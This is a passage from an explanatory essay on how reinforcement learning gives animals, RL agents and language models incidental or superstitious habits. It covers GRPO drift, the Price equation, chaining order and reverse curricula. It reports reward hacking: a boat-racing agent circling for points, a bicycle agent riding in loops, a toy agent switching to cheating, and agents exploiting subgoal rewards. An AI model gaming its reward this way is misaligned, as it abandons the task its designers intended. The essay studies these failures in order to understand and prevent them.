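For an irrelevant act, the standard deviation of one move is η√(p(1 − p)/G), where G is the number of attempts in the group. In the example this is √(0.16/8), or about 0.14. Because the moves are random, the typical displacement grows with the square root of their number, reaching roughly 1.4 after 100 updates. That would take the touch from 20% up to about 51%, or down to about 6%.

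Larger batches and smaller steps reduce drift. With 64 attempts per update instead of eight, the same range is about 13% to 29%. Cutting the step size to a tenth and making ten times as many updates has nearly the same effect, because errors cancel better over many small steps than over a few large ones. These figures are approximate because the size of the moves changes with p.

An agent has many acts that could drift. If an attempt at a long task could include a thousand optional habits, each as common and as irrelevant as the touch, we should expect about ten of them to appear in both successes and none of the failures in any one group. Someone who looked at the trained agent afterward would notice the habits that had become more common and might try to explain why each was useful.

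Because drift has no preferred direction, agents trained separately should end up with different habits. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained the same small language model 60 times with GRPO, using the same prompts in the same order. Every run ended up somewhat different. One version produced claims of human-like feelings, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. However, the model assigned the reward for each of its own answers, so a change in the model could also change what it was rewarded for. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the divergence was due to drift.

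### Why nothing has to remove the touch

Touching E takes a step, so with a discount of γ = 0.99, the food arrives one step later and is worth 1% less. If the agent still succeeds on only a quarter of its attempts, this reduction is tiny compared with the difference between success and failure. In a group with two successes, it changes the balance only when exactly one of them contains the touch, and it then lowers that success's score from about 1.73 to 1.72. Averaged over all such groups, the touch's logit falls by about 0.0005 per update, while a typical random change is 0.14. It would take roughly 90,000 groups for the steady decrease to match the accumulated random drift.

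The same 1% difference in reward matters much more once the agent nearly always succeeds. Suppose all eight attempts reach the food, but only one includes the touch. That attempt receives a reward of 0.99, and the others receive 1. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, which is now very small, so the attempt with the touch scores about −2.65. One update lowers the touch's logit by 0.33. With a discounted reward, the touch may therefore persist through most of training and disappear quickly near the end.

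An undiscounted outcome reward never creates this pressure. Many developers give 1 for a correct final result and 0 otherwise. If all eight attempts in a group succeed, their rewards are identical and each scores zero relative to the group average, so the touch stays at whatever frequency it has reached. Some developers discard such groups and keep only those with both successes and failures.

An act can also become too common for training to remove. If all eight attempts in a group include the touch, its share of the update is the sum of their scores, which is zero. When the agent touches E on 99% of attempts, this happens in about 92% of groups. Even a touch that lowers the reward then goes uncorrected, because the program has no attempt without it for comparison. A trainer whose rat touches E on every run has the same problem.

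In a related effect, language models that write out their reasoning before answering may fill it with odd or apparently nonsensical wording when developers reward only answers that a program can check. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) proves that this kind of training places no limit on how far the language can drift, whereas training a model to imitate examples does. In Koller's experiments, the drift arose when the model had to learn a kind of reasoning that could not be drawn out of the original model.

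A proof that reward permits drift doesn't show what causes it in a particular case. Koller also proves that limiting language drift limits the expected reward. Some of the strange wording may therefore help the model reach its answers, and if so, it is not incidental in the same sense as the touch.

### Common habits become more common

So far the touch has had its own logit, separate from the actions that determine success. If a policy instead chooses between whole ways of doing the task, the probability of the more common of two equally good ways tends to grow faster. The AI alignment research group Geodesic demonstrates this with a toy model with three actions, two with the same high reward and one with a lower reward.

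In this model, the average push on an action's logit is its probability multiplied by its advantage:

push on action k = πₖ(rₖ − average reward)

Suppose the agent touches E and succeeds on 40% of attempts, succeeds without touching E on 10%, and fails on the remaining 50%. The average reward is 0.5, so both kinds of success have an advantage of 0.5. The update is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 for success with the touch and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for success without it. After one update with a step size of 1, the share of successful attempts that include the touch rises from 80% to about 82%, although the touch added no reward.

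If the clean version had started at 40%, it would have pulled ahead instead. Geodesic proves that under the exact, continuous version of this rule, the ratio of the more common option to the less common one keeps increasing as long as some worse option remains. This effect weakens as failures become rare, so the lead may grow slowly late in training.

Real training uses a sample of attempts to estimate how much to reinforce each action. In Geodesic's simulations, agents that started with an equal chance of choosing either of two good options often ended up strongly favoring one. The agents varied more when the groups of attempts were small and the update steps were large. Chance gave one option an early lead, and later updates enlarged it. This feedback resembles the loop Skinner proposed in pigeons. Without it, random drift would probably produce fewer lasting habits.

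A higher reward can still reverse an early lead. Geodesic also modeled a choice between doing a task properly, which worked 80% of the time, and cheating, which always worked. When cheating was rare at the start, the agent first learned to do the task properly, but further training shifted it to cheating. By the same logic, the agent should eventually favor a clean run that earns 1% more than a run with the touch, but this could take longer than anyone trains it. Geodesic warns that these toy models do not prove that large language models behave this way, and that the exact pattern depends on the softmax design.

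Huang, Xu and Li (2026) reach a similar conclusion about larger systems in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. They define a strategy as a set of attempts that updates tend to strengthen or weaken together. They prove that GRPO and two related methods will probably put nearly all of the probability for a task on one strategy, under conditions that they argue match ordinary training. In their experiments, accuracy later fell abruptly in two families of language models. If one strategy takes over, the agent will keep any unnecessary actions that are part of it.

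### From chance to correlation

The drift explanation applies only if the touch and success are unrelated. If the touch tends to accompany something useful, such as a pause to look at the light, the scores no longer balance. Larger batches will not correct this, because the correlation is real, and they may even make the touch spread more reliably.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer's Price equation measures this effect. Let s be the trait score of an attempt, for example 1 if it contains the touch and 0 otherwise. The trait level T is the average of s over all attempts, weighted by how likely each attempt is. One update changes the probability of each attempt from Pr to Pr′, and the ratio between them is

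ω = Pr′ / Pr

The new probabilities still have to add up to 1, so the average of ω under the old probabilities, written E[ω], is 1. To find the new trait level, we can take the average of ωs over the old attempts. The change is therefore

ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s]

Since E[ω] is 1, we can multiply the last term by it without changing anything:

ΔT = E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

This is the definition of covariance. The touch becomes more common exactly when updates favor the attempts that contain it.

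Some traits need another term. Suppose s measures activity inside a neural network, which can change for the same text after an update. If the score of an attempt changes by Δs, then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

Biologists call the first term selection and the second transmission. The transmission term is zero for a visible act such as the touch, because a recorded run either contains the touch or does not, whichever version of the agent produced it.

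The equation also holds when the correlation is due to luck. In the lucky group of eight, runs with the touch became 0.278/0.2 = 1.39 times as likely, and the equation gives 0.2 × 1.39 − 0.2 = 0.078, which matches the increase from 0.2 to 0.278. We therefore can't tell from a single covariance whether a correlation is luck or steady.

In the small simulation described earlier, Soubki and colleagues could calculate every term exactly. An action had the trait if

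m = μ + cz + √(1 − c²)·ξ

was above zero, where z is the action's hidden quality, ξ is random noise, μ sets how common the trait is and c sets how closely it follows quality. Over 2,000 updates, the total of the covariances matched the trait's path.

Each prompt in this simulation had its own logits, so a behavior learned by chance on one prompt could not affect the others, and many such accidents would cancel out in the average. A neural network uses the same parameters for many prompts, so a behavior it learns by chance on one task can spread to others, which the simulation could not show.

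### Following the wrong hint

Soubki and colleagues then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. A typical question was to compute (36 + 22) × 6, with a mention that another person had suggested answer D. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. In different versions of the training, the suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and another version had no suggestions. They trained three models for 100 updates each in every version.

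To see whether a model followed hints, the team asked it 512 questions with wrong hints. They compared how often it chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested that answer with how often it chose the same answer when the hint suggested a different wrong one. A model that ignored hints would score close to 0, and one that always followed them would score close to 1.

One of the three models trained with 50% accurate hints came to follow almost every wrong hint, as did two of the three at 75% and two of the three at 90%. The effect stayed near zero for models whose hints were right 10% or 25% of the time. With four possible answers, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so we would expect the correlation to disappear there. The final estimates from the Price equation, averaged over the three models in each version, were within 0.016 of the measured changes.

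The models could have learned the arithmetic, since those trained without hints answered 99% of the test questions correctly. When hints are right half the time, a model that follows them earns only about half of the available reward. One possible reason it gets stuck is that all eight answers to a question follow the same hint. The answers are then all correct or all wrong, so their scores are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

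I think this makes hint-following a less clear case of hitchhiking than the touch, which never causes success. While a model is still bad at arithmetic, following a hint that is right 90% of the time directly causes correct answers. It is a useful shortcut during training that fails later, like running to the right to find a coin. The equation works equally well for both behaviors, but a developer who wanted to remove one would need to know whether it had helped cause success.

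### Inside the network

A trait can be invisible in the output. Soubki and colleagues also trained a model on school mathematics problems and tracked 15 features identified by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into thousands of features. Before training, five of the 15 had the strongest positive correlation with correct answers, five had the strongest negative correlation, and five had almost none.

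The team trained only the layers after the one where they measured the features, so the features of a given text could not change and the transmission term was zero. Over 20 updates, the positively correlated features generally became more active and the negatively correlated ones less active. Both groups leveled off after about three to five updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving. The changes estimated from the equation correlated with the measured changes at 0.98.

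That agreement is not very surprising, because the Price equation follows from the definitions and no experiment could have shown it to be false. The experiments showed that a limited sample of outputs gives a good estimate of its terms. They also showed that the correlation before training usually indicated which way a feature would move, which is more informative because it could have turned out otherwise.

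### Can anyone predict which traits will spread?

The Price equation can account for a change only after the model has been updated, because calculating ω requires the probabilities after the update. Soubki and colleagues state this limitation and note that a forecast would need further assumptions about how the policy and the trait develop.

Correlation with reward does not reliably predict which behaviors will increase during training either. In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) found that a small language model began to write much longer answers during GRPO, even though longer answers to the same question were slightly less likely to be correct. On one set of mathematics problems, the average length rose from 585 tokens to 964 within ten updates. This is consistent with the Price equation, because ω measures how much an attempt's probability changed, not how much reward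 it earned.

The two can differ because a small change to some combinations of a network's parameters has a very large effect on its output. Lin and colleagues call the size of this effect μ and split the relation between length and reward into separate directions in the parameter space. If z and r are the parts of length and reward that lie along a direction, then

covariance with reward = Σ zr + a remainder

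initial change in length = Σ μzr

For example, suppose zr is +0.01 in a steep direction with μ = 10 and −0.03 in a shallow one with μ = 1, and the remainder is zero. The covariance with reward is 0.01 − 0.03 = −0.02, so longer answers earn less on average. But the change in length is 10 × 0.01 − 1 × 0.03 = +0.07, so the answers get longer.

Lin and colleagues calculated this from the untrained model in three settings and correctly predicted whether answers would lengthen or shorten in each. In one setting, where the model had to answer within 32 tokens, the average length fell from 28.8 tokens to 8 in five updates. Three correct predictions are not strong evidence, because random guessing would get all three right one time in eight, and all three settings used the same model. The formula also assumes an idealized update. They found that the immediate effect of the first real update was to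 shorten answers slightly, and that the lengthening came from small pushes that added up over later updates.

Their analysis suggests that most of the early lengthening was unnecessary. Mathematically reducing the influence of the steepest directions removed 85–87% of the predicted growth in length but kept 87–96% of the predicted gain in accuracy. Doing this during training worked less well. Mild damping shortened the answers with little loss of accuracy, but strong damping made the model considerably less accurate.

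Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a broader framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can compare and test explanations they would otherwise only argue about. Researchers can use it to study where a change in a trait comes from, as well as the total change. For the touch on E, a developer would want to know whether the pressure came from one unusual task or from many.

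The variety of training tasks may influence which behaviors an agent learns. *Physics of RL* examines this with a toy model of reward-seeking, in which an agent reasons about what will earn reward. The rarer this reasoning is at first, the more varied the training has to be for it to become dominant, but enough variety can overcome even a very low starting probability. Every task could reinforce a general habit, while only one panel could reinforce a touch on E.

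### Monkeys that ranked random pictures

A very simple program that learns from rewards can also develop superstitious preferences, so its behavior can be compared with an animal's. In *Superstitious learning of abstract order from random reinforcement*, Jin, Jensen and colleagues (2022) showed three monkeys pairs of pictures and let them choose one by touching it. Some pairs came from a set of five pictures with a hidden ranking, and choosing the higher-ranked picture always earned a reward. Other pairs came from a set of five pictures with no ranking, and the reward was random. The monkeys learned from neighboring pairs and later saw every possible pair, with new pictures in each session.

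The monkeys learned the real ranking, but they also chose among the unranked pictures as if they were ranked too. If a monkey's earlier choices suggested that it ranked one picture far above another, it usually chose the higher one when the two were later newly paired.

For comparison, Jin and colleagues simulated Q-learning, which keeps an estimated value, Q, for each choice and updates it after a reward c:

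Q ← Q + α(c − Q)

The program usually chose the picture with the higher value, and it updated only the chosen picture's value. This can create a preference between equally rewarding pictures. Suppose every value starts at zero and choosing any picture is rewarded 75% of the time. If the program happens to choose one picture early, that picture's value rises toward 0.75 while the values of the pictures it rarely chooses stay near zero, so it keeps choosing the same one.

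When the reward did not depend on which unranked picture the monkey chose, Q-learning produced rankings about as strong as the monkeys' own, although its rankings carried over less well to new pairs. Jin and colleagues then changed the task so that consistent preferences earned less reward. A picture the monkey had just chosen led to a reward 30% of the time, and one it had passed over three times in a row did so about 76% of the time. The best strategy was to choose all the pictures equally often.

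Under this rule, the simulated program no longer formed reliable rankings. The monkeys' rankings weakened but did not disappear, and in two of the three animals they still carried over to new pairs. The monkeys earned a reward on 46% of these trials, compared with 78% for the ranked pictures. They were about as likely to repeat a choice after a reward as after a failure, which is hard to explain if rewards were driving the preference.

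Jin and colleagues suggest that the monkeys expected every set to have an order because so many others did, but they acknowledge that this does not explain which order a monkey settled on. Another possibility is that each monkey liked some pictures more than others. Jin and colleagues also tested only one basic algorithm. One with a built-in tendency to repeat its past choices, or with different starting values for different pictures, might have kept its rankings too. The comparison rules out one simple form of reward learning as the whole explanation for the monkeys' behavior, but not every kind of learning algorithm.

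## Does it matter whether a chain is taught from the front or from the back?

A trainer who teaches the panel one press at a time has to begin with either A or D. According to Bailey, researchers who teach animals sequences of lever presses mostly begin with the last press, although few have compared the two orders directly.

### The case for each order

In backward chaining, pressing D produces food throughout training. When the trainer adds C, pressing it turns on the white light, which is by then an established conditioned reinforcer. Each new press therefore leads directly to steps the learner already knows how to complete.

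In forward chaining, a press on A alone stops earning a reward once the trainer adds B. By Killeen's weights, the press on A gets 25% of the food's effect when A is the whole task, then 19%, 14% and 11% as the chain grows. In backward chaining, A starts at 11% and stays there. A learner trained forward therefore goes through some extinction each time the trainer adds a link.

The main argument for forward chaining is that food directly follows every press at some stage of training. In backward chaining, food directly follows only D, and the lights have to reinforce the other presses. If the lights are weak reinforcers, forward chaining should work better. *Ordering Behavior*, a Brazilian report on experiments with college students, concludes that forward chaining does work better, both for this reason and because people are used to learning verbal material from the beginning.

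A mathematical model of animal learning in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* shows why it helps to start near the food. If every mistake sends the animal back to the first step, learning time grows exponentially with the length of the chain. The time is much shorter if the animal starts at a random step on just 10% of attempts. A squirrel that finds a hazelnut with a cracked shell, for example, can practice prying it open before it has learned to bite through a whole one. But the model compares these random starts with learning the entire chain unaided, not with forward training, in which the trainer avoids the same problem by giving food after the early steps.

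### Where the touch could get in

The experiments comparing the two orders did not count extra acts separately, so we can only infer where the touch on E would enter.

Suppose a learner trained forward has mastered A and B and expects food after B. The trainer then withholds the food until the learner also presses C. The learner presses B, gets nothing, and tries whatever is nearby, as animals often do early in extinction. It touches E, then presses C and eats. The touch gets 19% of the food's effect and C gets 25%, so the touch could easily become part of the chain between B and C, where we found it.

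A learner trained backward first meets the blue light at this point. It still has to search for C, and may touch E while searching, even though it has not lost an expected reward. If it then presses C and D, the touch of E gets 14% of the food's effect plus 19% of the white light's.

The two orders also differ in how much practice the faulty link gets afterward. Suppose the touch appears as soon as the trainer introduces C, and each stage of training lasts 50 rewarded runs. The forward learner will touch E on 100 rewarded runs, because only D remains to be added. The backward learner will touch it on 150, because it still has to learn B and A. If the extra act falls between A and B instead, the forward learner gets more practice at it. We might therefore expect forward chaining to leave more extra acts near the start of a chain and backward chaining more near the end. Filming the runs would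 be an easy way to test this.

Johansen and colleagues write that backward chaining "prunes the causal net", meaning that it narrows down which events could have led to the reinforcer. This is a clear advantage over teaching the whole task at once, but less clearly one over forward chaining, which also begins with a single press followed by food. In forward chaining the newest press always comes right before the food, while in backward chaining it gets further from the food at each stage. The backward learner has at least practiced the steps in between well, so it has less opportunity to pick up new accidental behaviors there.

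### Comparisons in people

The strongest result for forward chaining comes from an experiment Weiss published in 1978. Ten first-year psychology students earned points for pressing buttons in the right order, and each learned four six-press sequences. According to Bailey, the students made significantly more errors on the sequences they learned backward, and no student learned any backward sequence with fewer errors than a forward one.

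Other experiments found little or no difference. Bailey describes a 1999 study by Smith in which people learned a long series of steps on foot. Backward chaining produced slightly more errors than forward chaining, but not significantly more. Teaching the whole task at once was clearly worse than either. In an online textbook, Dewey (2007) describes how Cox and Boren taught US Army technicians a 72-action procedure for preparing a missile and found no advantage in starting from the end.

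*An Assessment of the Efficiency of and Child Preference for Forward and Backward Chaining* (Slocum and Tiger, 2011) reviews two more comparisons. Walls and colleagues taught 22 adults with intellectual disabilities to assemble a bicycle brake, a meat grinder and a carburetor, and the two orders led to similar errors and training times. Hur and Osborne taught children with more severe disabilities to make a corsage in 18 steps, and the children needed about the same number of trials with either order. In a 1984 review, Spooner and Spooner suggested that different learners might do better with different orders.

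Slocum and Tiger tested this idea with four children aged 10 to 12 who attended a school for children with developmental and learning disabilities. The children learned "dances" made up of movements such as touching their nose, patting their lap and clapping. At each of four lengths, a child learned one dance forward and another backward, in alternating sessions, until it could do the dance correctly three times in a row. The table gives the number of trials each child needed, with backward chaining first:

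| Steps in the dance | Paul | Daniel | Katie | Bella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 / 32 | 11 / 20 | 14 / 14 | 21 / 18 |
| 6 | 39 / 52 | 34 / 37 | 29 / 30 | 45 / 40 |
| 9 | 78 / 78 | 60 / 57 | 88 / 70 | 94 / 84 |
| 18 | 147 / 155 | 128 / 119 | 155 / 120 | 175 / 170 |

Forward chaining was faster in eight comparisons and backward chaining in six, with two ties. In total, the children needed 1,096 trials with forward chaining and 1,138 with backward chaining, a difference of about 4%. Daniel needed 233 trials with each, and only Bella always learned faster with the same order.

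The procedure probably made the two orders more alike than they usually are. In both, the teacher guided the child's hands through the steps the child had not yet learned, and the child got 30 seconds with a favorite toy only after the whole dance. A child learning forward got praise right after their own steps, but the toy never directly followed an early step. A pause of more than a second between mastered steps also counted as a mistake, which would have discouraged slow extra movements in both orders.

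Slocum and Tiger then let the children choose a teaching method by touching a colored card. Three children switched between forward and backward chaining. Paul, who had usually learned faster with backward chaining, chose the purple card for forward chaining seven times in a row. He asked why he would switch to another color if purple got him his toy. Slocum and Tiger suspect that he kept choosing purple because that choice was rewarded the first time. If so, always choosing purple was an incidental behavior, since he would also have got the toy by choosing backward chaining.

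I would not choose a teaching order for people based on these results. Weiss's finding is hard to dismiss, but it concerns arbitrary button presses. The advantage mostly disappears with tasks such as assembling a brake, where each step leaves a visible result that can cue the next, whichever end the teacher starts from.

### A comparison in rats

Bailey's experiment contradicts Dewey's statement that backward chaining is the only way to teach animals arbitrary sequences. Five rats learned sequences of up to four lever presses by forward chaining and five by backward chaining, with a different tone for each link. To move from one press to two, a rat had to make ten correct presses in a row. Each further link required five correct chains in a row.

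Bailey scored a session by the average length of the chains that earned pellets. A perfect rat would earn 10 pellets for single presses, 5 for pairs, 5 for triples and 50 for full chains, which gives

(10 × 1 + 5 × 2 + 5 × 3 + 50 × 4) / 70 = 3.36

Before Bailey gave the rats any drugs, the forward and backward groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.33). Later, when Bailey tested different doses of amphetamine, the backward group did better on new sequences that never used the same lever twice in a row (p = 0.019). The groups did not differ reliably on new sequences that did repeat a lever, or on a sequence they already knew. With five rats per group and several comparisons, one positive result is only modest evidence for backward chaining.

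The experiment also could not have detected the touch on E. A press on the wrong lever darkened the chamber for two seconds and sent the rat back to the start of the current chain, so no rewarded run could include an extra press. A rat might have turned around or sniffed the wall on every run without affecting its score.

### Starting an agent near the goal

A programmer can place the learner in the middle of a task as often as needed, which a dog trainer usually can't do. A reverse curriculum starts the agent near the goal and gradually moves the starting point back. The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) traces the idea to an early method by Asada and colleagues called "learning from easy missions".

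An untrained agent that picks levers at random will press A, B, C and D without a mistake on about one attempt in 625 (0.2⁴). If it starts under the white light, with only one press left, it will succeed on one attempt in five. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this: an agent that gets each of n steps right with probability p completes the whole task with probability pⁿ, while working backward splits the task into n searches that each succeed with probability of about p. On the panel, the agent would need about 20 attempts to find all four presses, assuming it remembers each one after a single success.

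In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Florensa, Held and colleagues automated the choice of starting points. Their program takes random steps away from the goal to find nearby states, trains the agent from these, and then takes more random steps to find states further away. According to the survey, the program expands only from states where the agent's expected reward falls between a lower and an upper limit. The agent learns little from states where it nearly always fails or already nearly always succeeds.

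This would not work on the panel, because no press turns the light back from white to blue. When a task can't be run in reverse, a programmer can take the starting points from a demonstration. In 2018, Salimans and Chen used a single recording of a person playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. They started the agent near the end of the recording and moved the start earlier whenever the agent could match the person's score. Backplay, which Resnick and colleagues introduced the same year, also works backward through one demonstration. *Automated curriculum generation for Policy Gradients from Demonstrations* (2019) builds the stages of a curriculum from demonstrations too.

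### Giving a language model part of the answer

For a language model, the equivalent of starting under the white light is reading most of a correct solution and writing the end. Amani and colleagues' method, AdaBack, gives the model the beginning of a worked solution and rewards it for reaching the right answer. If the model's average reward on a problem passes a threshold, AdaBack reveals less of that solution next time; otherwise, it reveals more.

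The first test of AdaBack used an artificial task with 16 steps. At each step the model writes a free digit (0 or 1), then a check digit that depends on the input, the free digit and the previous check digit. Guessing gets every digit right once in 65,536 attempts, but half the time when all but the last step is revealed. A small model trained with AdaBack learned the task in under 700 iterations. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it never received more than the 0.1 reward for using the right format. An older method, R3, trains on starting points from all along the solution at once, and its average reward had reached only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations. So the gradual order seems to matter as well as the easier starting points.

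The gains on real mathematics problems were smaller. On a difficult set, a three-billion-parameter model first trained on worked solutions answered 12.5% correctly with AdaBack and 9.1% without. On an easier set, it did slightly worse with AdaBack, at 70.7% compared with 72.7%. Models that could already solve nearly all the training problems gained nothing. Havrilla and colleagues had earlier tested starting models partway through solutions and found negligible gains.

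More recent methods differ mainly in how they shorten the revealed part. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) includes experiments that shorten it on a fixed schedule. *IRIS* (2026) moves through set stages, from nearly complete solutions to the question alone. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) keeps adjusting the length for each problem, because a problem with the same hint gets easier as the model improves.

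These experiments measured correct answers, not unnecessary steps, but the arithmetic of drift suggests how a reverse curriculum would affect those steps. The model doesn't write the revealed steps, so nothing in them gets credit. If a long task has room for a thousand optional habits, an attempt that covers only the last tenth has room for about a hundred. In the earlier example with two successes and six failures, we would then expect about one habit to line up with success by chance, instead of ten. But an agent that always fails scores zero on every attempt and can't pick up any habits, while a curriculum that keeps the success rate near 50% makes almost every group of attempts contribute to learning. It therefore speeds up accidental learning along with the intended kind.

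Rewarding the early part of a solution even if the rest goes wrong is a closer parallel to forward chaining. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) tested this by rewarding everything a model wrote before its first incorrect step. The model became more accurate but also began dividing its reasoning into more steps. When the last stretch before the mistake was left unrewarded, the number of steps fell substantially and accuracy improved further. The extra steps probably spread because the reward covered them directly, so they reflect a badly designed intermediate reward and not just the teaching order. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) warns that simple rewards for partial progress often lead to worse final policies, and proposes a way of rewarding segments of a solution that avoids this bias.

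### Tied to the demonstrated route

Working backward from a demonstration can also teach an agent the demonstrator's unnecessary actions. Suppose the demonstrator rests a hand on E before pressing C. An agent that sees the panel through a camera will then practice from "blue light, arm on E" and learn that this state leads to food. When the program moves the start back to the press on B, the agent has learned to continue from E but has never tried going straight from B to C. Moving to E first will therefore look better to the agent, even though it wastes a step.

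The agent doesn't have to copy the demonstration, because the reward depends on the outcome. Salimans and Chen's agent mostly followed the recorded route but beat the demonstrator's score by picking up extra diamonds. Backplay can find a shorter route than a flawed demonstration took. But an agent is more likely to learn to pick up a reward along the way than to drop a wasted step that reduces its reward by 1%.

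The free digits in Amani and colleagues' task show how the same thing could happen in a language model. The example solutions used random values for these digits. If every example had used 1, the model would have had much less practice continuing from a 0, although a 0 is just as correct. It might then have learned always to write 1, only because the examples did.

The choice of starting points can cause problems even without a demonstrator. A learner placed under the blue light has not just pressed B, which could matter because Thrailkill and Bouton found in rats that a later act in a chain can depend on the act before it. Amani and colleagues address the equivalent problem by occasionally giving the model no hint during training, since it will get none in the test. On the panel, the programmer could also vary the arm's position at the start of each attempt, so that the agent learns to reach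 C from places other than E.

### Skills that end where the next can begin

Konidaris and Barto's skill chaining (2009) lets an agent build a chain backward without a trainer or demonstrator to divide up the task. The agent first learns a skill that reaches the goal. It then learns from its successes and failures which states the skill works from. These states are called the skill's initiation set. The agent next learns a new skill that reaches this set, learns the new skill's own initiation set, and repeats the process until the chain extends back to its usual starting point. Konidaris and Barto tested the method on a simulated pinball task, in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles and into a hole.

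In principle, each skill only has to bring the agent to a state where the next skill works, so it need not include anything extra. But the agent has to estimate those states, the next skill's initiation set, from experience. If its arm happened to be on E in most of its early successes with C, it might conclude that pressing C works only from there. Pressing B, the skill before it, would then count as complete only once the arm had moved to E. Trying C from other positions would correct the mistake, but the agent has little reason to try a skill where it expects to fail. In hierarchical systems that reward each skill for reaching its target, touching E, which began by chance, would now earn its own reward.

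## What goes wrong when subgoals carry their own rewards?

An agent that uses skill chaining finds its own subgoals, but more often a designer picks them and rewards each one, because the agent might otherwise never complete the whole task by chance. The agent can then collect these rewards without getting closer to the goal. It may stay at one stage, repeat it, or complete it in a way that makes the next stage impossible.

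DeepMind researchers Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) ran into several of these problems when they taught a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego brick on another, as described in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. They compared four sets of rewards and trained ten agents with each. Reaching the brick earned 0.125, lifting it at least three centimeters earned 0.25, and stacking it earned 1.

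| Rewards | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| Stacking only | Nothing |
| Grasping and stacking | To grasp, but very slowly |
| Reaching, grasping and stacking | To grasp much sooner, but nothing beyond that |
| All three, plus rewards that rose smoothly as the arm neared the brick and the brick neared its place | The whole task |

Agents rewarded only for stacking had nothing to learn from, since random movements almost never pick up one brick and set it down on another. Rewards for each stage solved that problem but created new ones. Some agents would not stack the brick, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began.

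Suppose 100 steps remain, and lowering the brick and letting go takes five steps that earn nothing. Holding on earns 0.25 per step, or 25 in total. A successful stack earns 1 per step for the remaining 95 steps, or 95 in total, and a failed one earns nothing. Without discounting, stacking is worth trying only if it works more than 26% of the time, and an agent early in training succeeds far less often than that. The best policy under these rewards is still to stack the brick, as the designers wanted, but an agent that is bad at stacking earns more by holding on. The Brelands' raccoon also held on to its coin, although it earned nothing by doing so.

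Holding the brick is a clear case of a behavior directly rewarded by a badly designed intermediate reward. So is flipping the brick, which the agent did because the program measured the grasp from the wrong point on it. In a third failure, the agent gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. It was rewarded for this grip, but no more than for a better one, so chance or the ease of the movement may have determined which grip it learned.

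### Going around in circles

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. In a passage that Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they report that the agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters. Their scheme directly rewarded this circling, because the agent earned a reward on the part of each circle that led toward the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

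Klassen illustrates the problem with a simple numerical example. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move forward. A move forward then earns 2 and a move back earns −1, so the pair earns 1 and leaves the bicycle where it was. Without a discount or a time limit, repeating the pair enough times earns more than reaching the goal.

The best-known case is a boat-racing game, CoastRunners. As OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains, players score by hitting targets along the course, not by moving along it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, yet scored 20% more on average than human players. The agent earned points directly for circling and none for crashing, but crashes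 didn't reduce its score enough for it to learn to avoid them.

DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. However, OpenAI had not added them to a reward for finishing, but used the game's own score as the reward and assumed that a high score meant a good race. A remedy that preserves the best policy for the original reward would therefore preserve the circling.

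Whether a loop beats the goal can depend on the discount. Suppose a checkpoint pays 1 every five steps for as long as the agent keeps returning to it, while finishing pays 10 after ten steps and ends the episode. The two choices are worth

loop = γ⁵ + γ¹⁰ + γ¹⁵ + … = γ⁵ / (1 − γ⁵)

finish = 10γ¹⁰

| Discount γ | Loop forever | Finish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 0.95 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| 0.99 | 19.4 | 9.0 |

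Finishing is better only if the discount factor γ is between about 0.65 and 0.976. Below that range, the reward for finishing is too far away to count for much, and above it, the endless checkpoint rewards add up to more. So a programmer who raises γ from 0.95 to 0.99 to make the agent plan further ahead gets an agent that never finishes. Making the checkpoint reward smaller helps, but it has to be below about 0.47 when γ is 0.99, and below 0.05 when γ is 0.999.

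A time limit can hide the problem. If an episode lasts at most 200 steps, there is no discount, and the agent can tell how much time is left, it does best to go around 38 times and then finish in the last ten steps, for a total reward of 48. Someone who checked only whether the agent finished would record a success, although 190 of its 200 steps were unnecessary.

Even very small rewards can draw agents away from the main goal. Ubisoft's game *Roller Champions* has two teams of skaters who carry a ball past a series of checkpoints and then throw it through a goal. In *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*, Iskander, Alonso and colleagues (2020) gave the agents a reward of 2 for each point scored and much less for each checkpoint. To encourage skating on the walls, they added a reward of at most 0.003 for the player with the ball, depending on how high up the wall that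 player was. The agents soon unlearned scoring and skated on the walls instead.

A single point was worth about 667 of the largest wall-skating rewards, but scoring ended the training episode, so the agents could no longer earn wall-skating rewards in it. A reward for passing the ball caused the same problem. Both failures came from rewarding a behavior directly, and neither reward turned out to be necessary. When Iskander and colleagues rewarded only progress toward winning, the agents still passed to each other and skated on the walls to avoid opponents.

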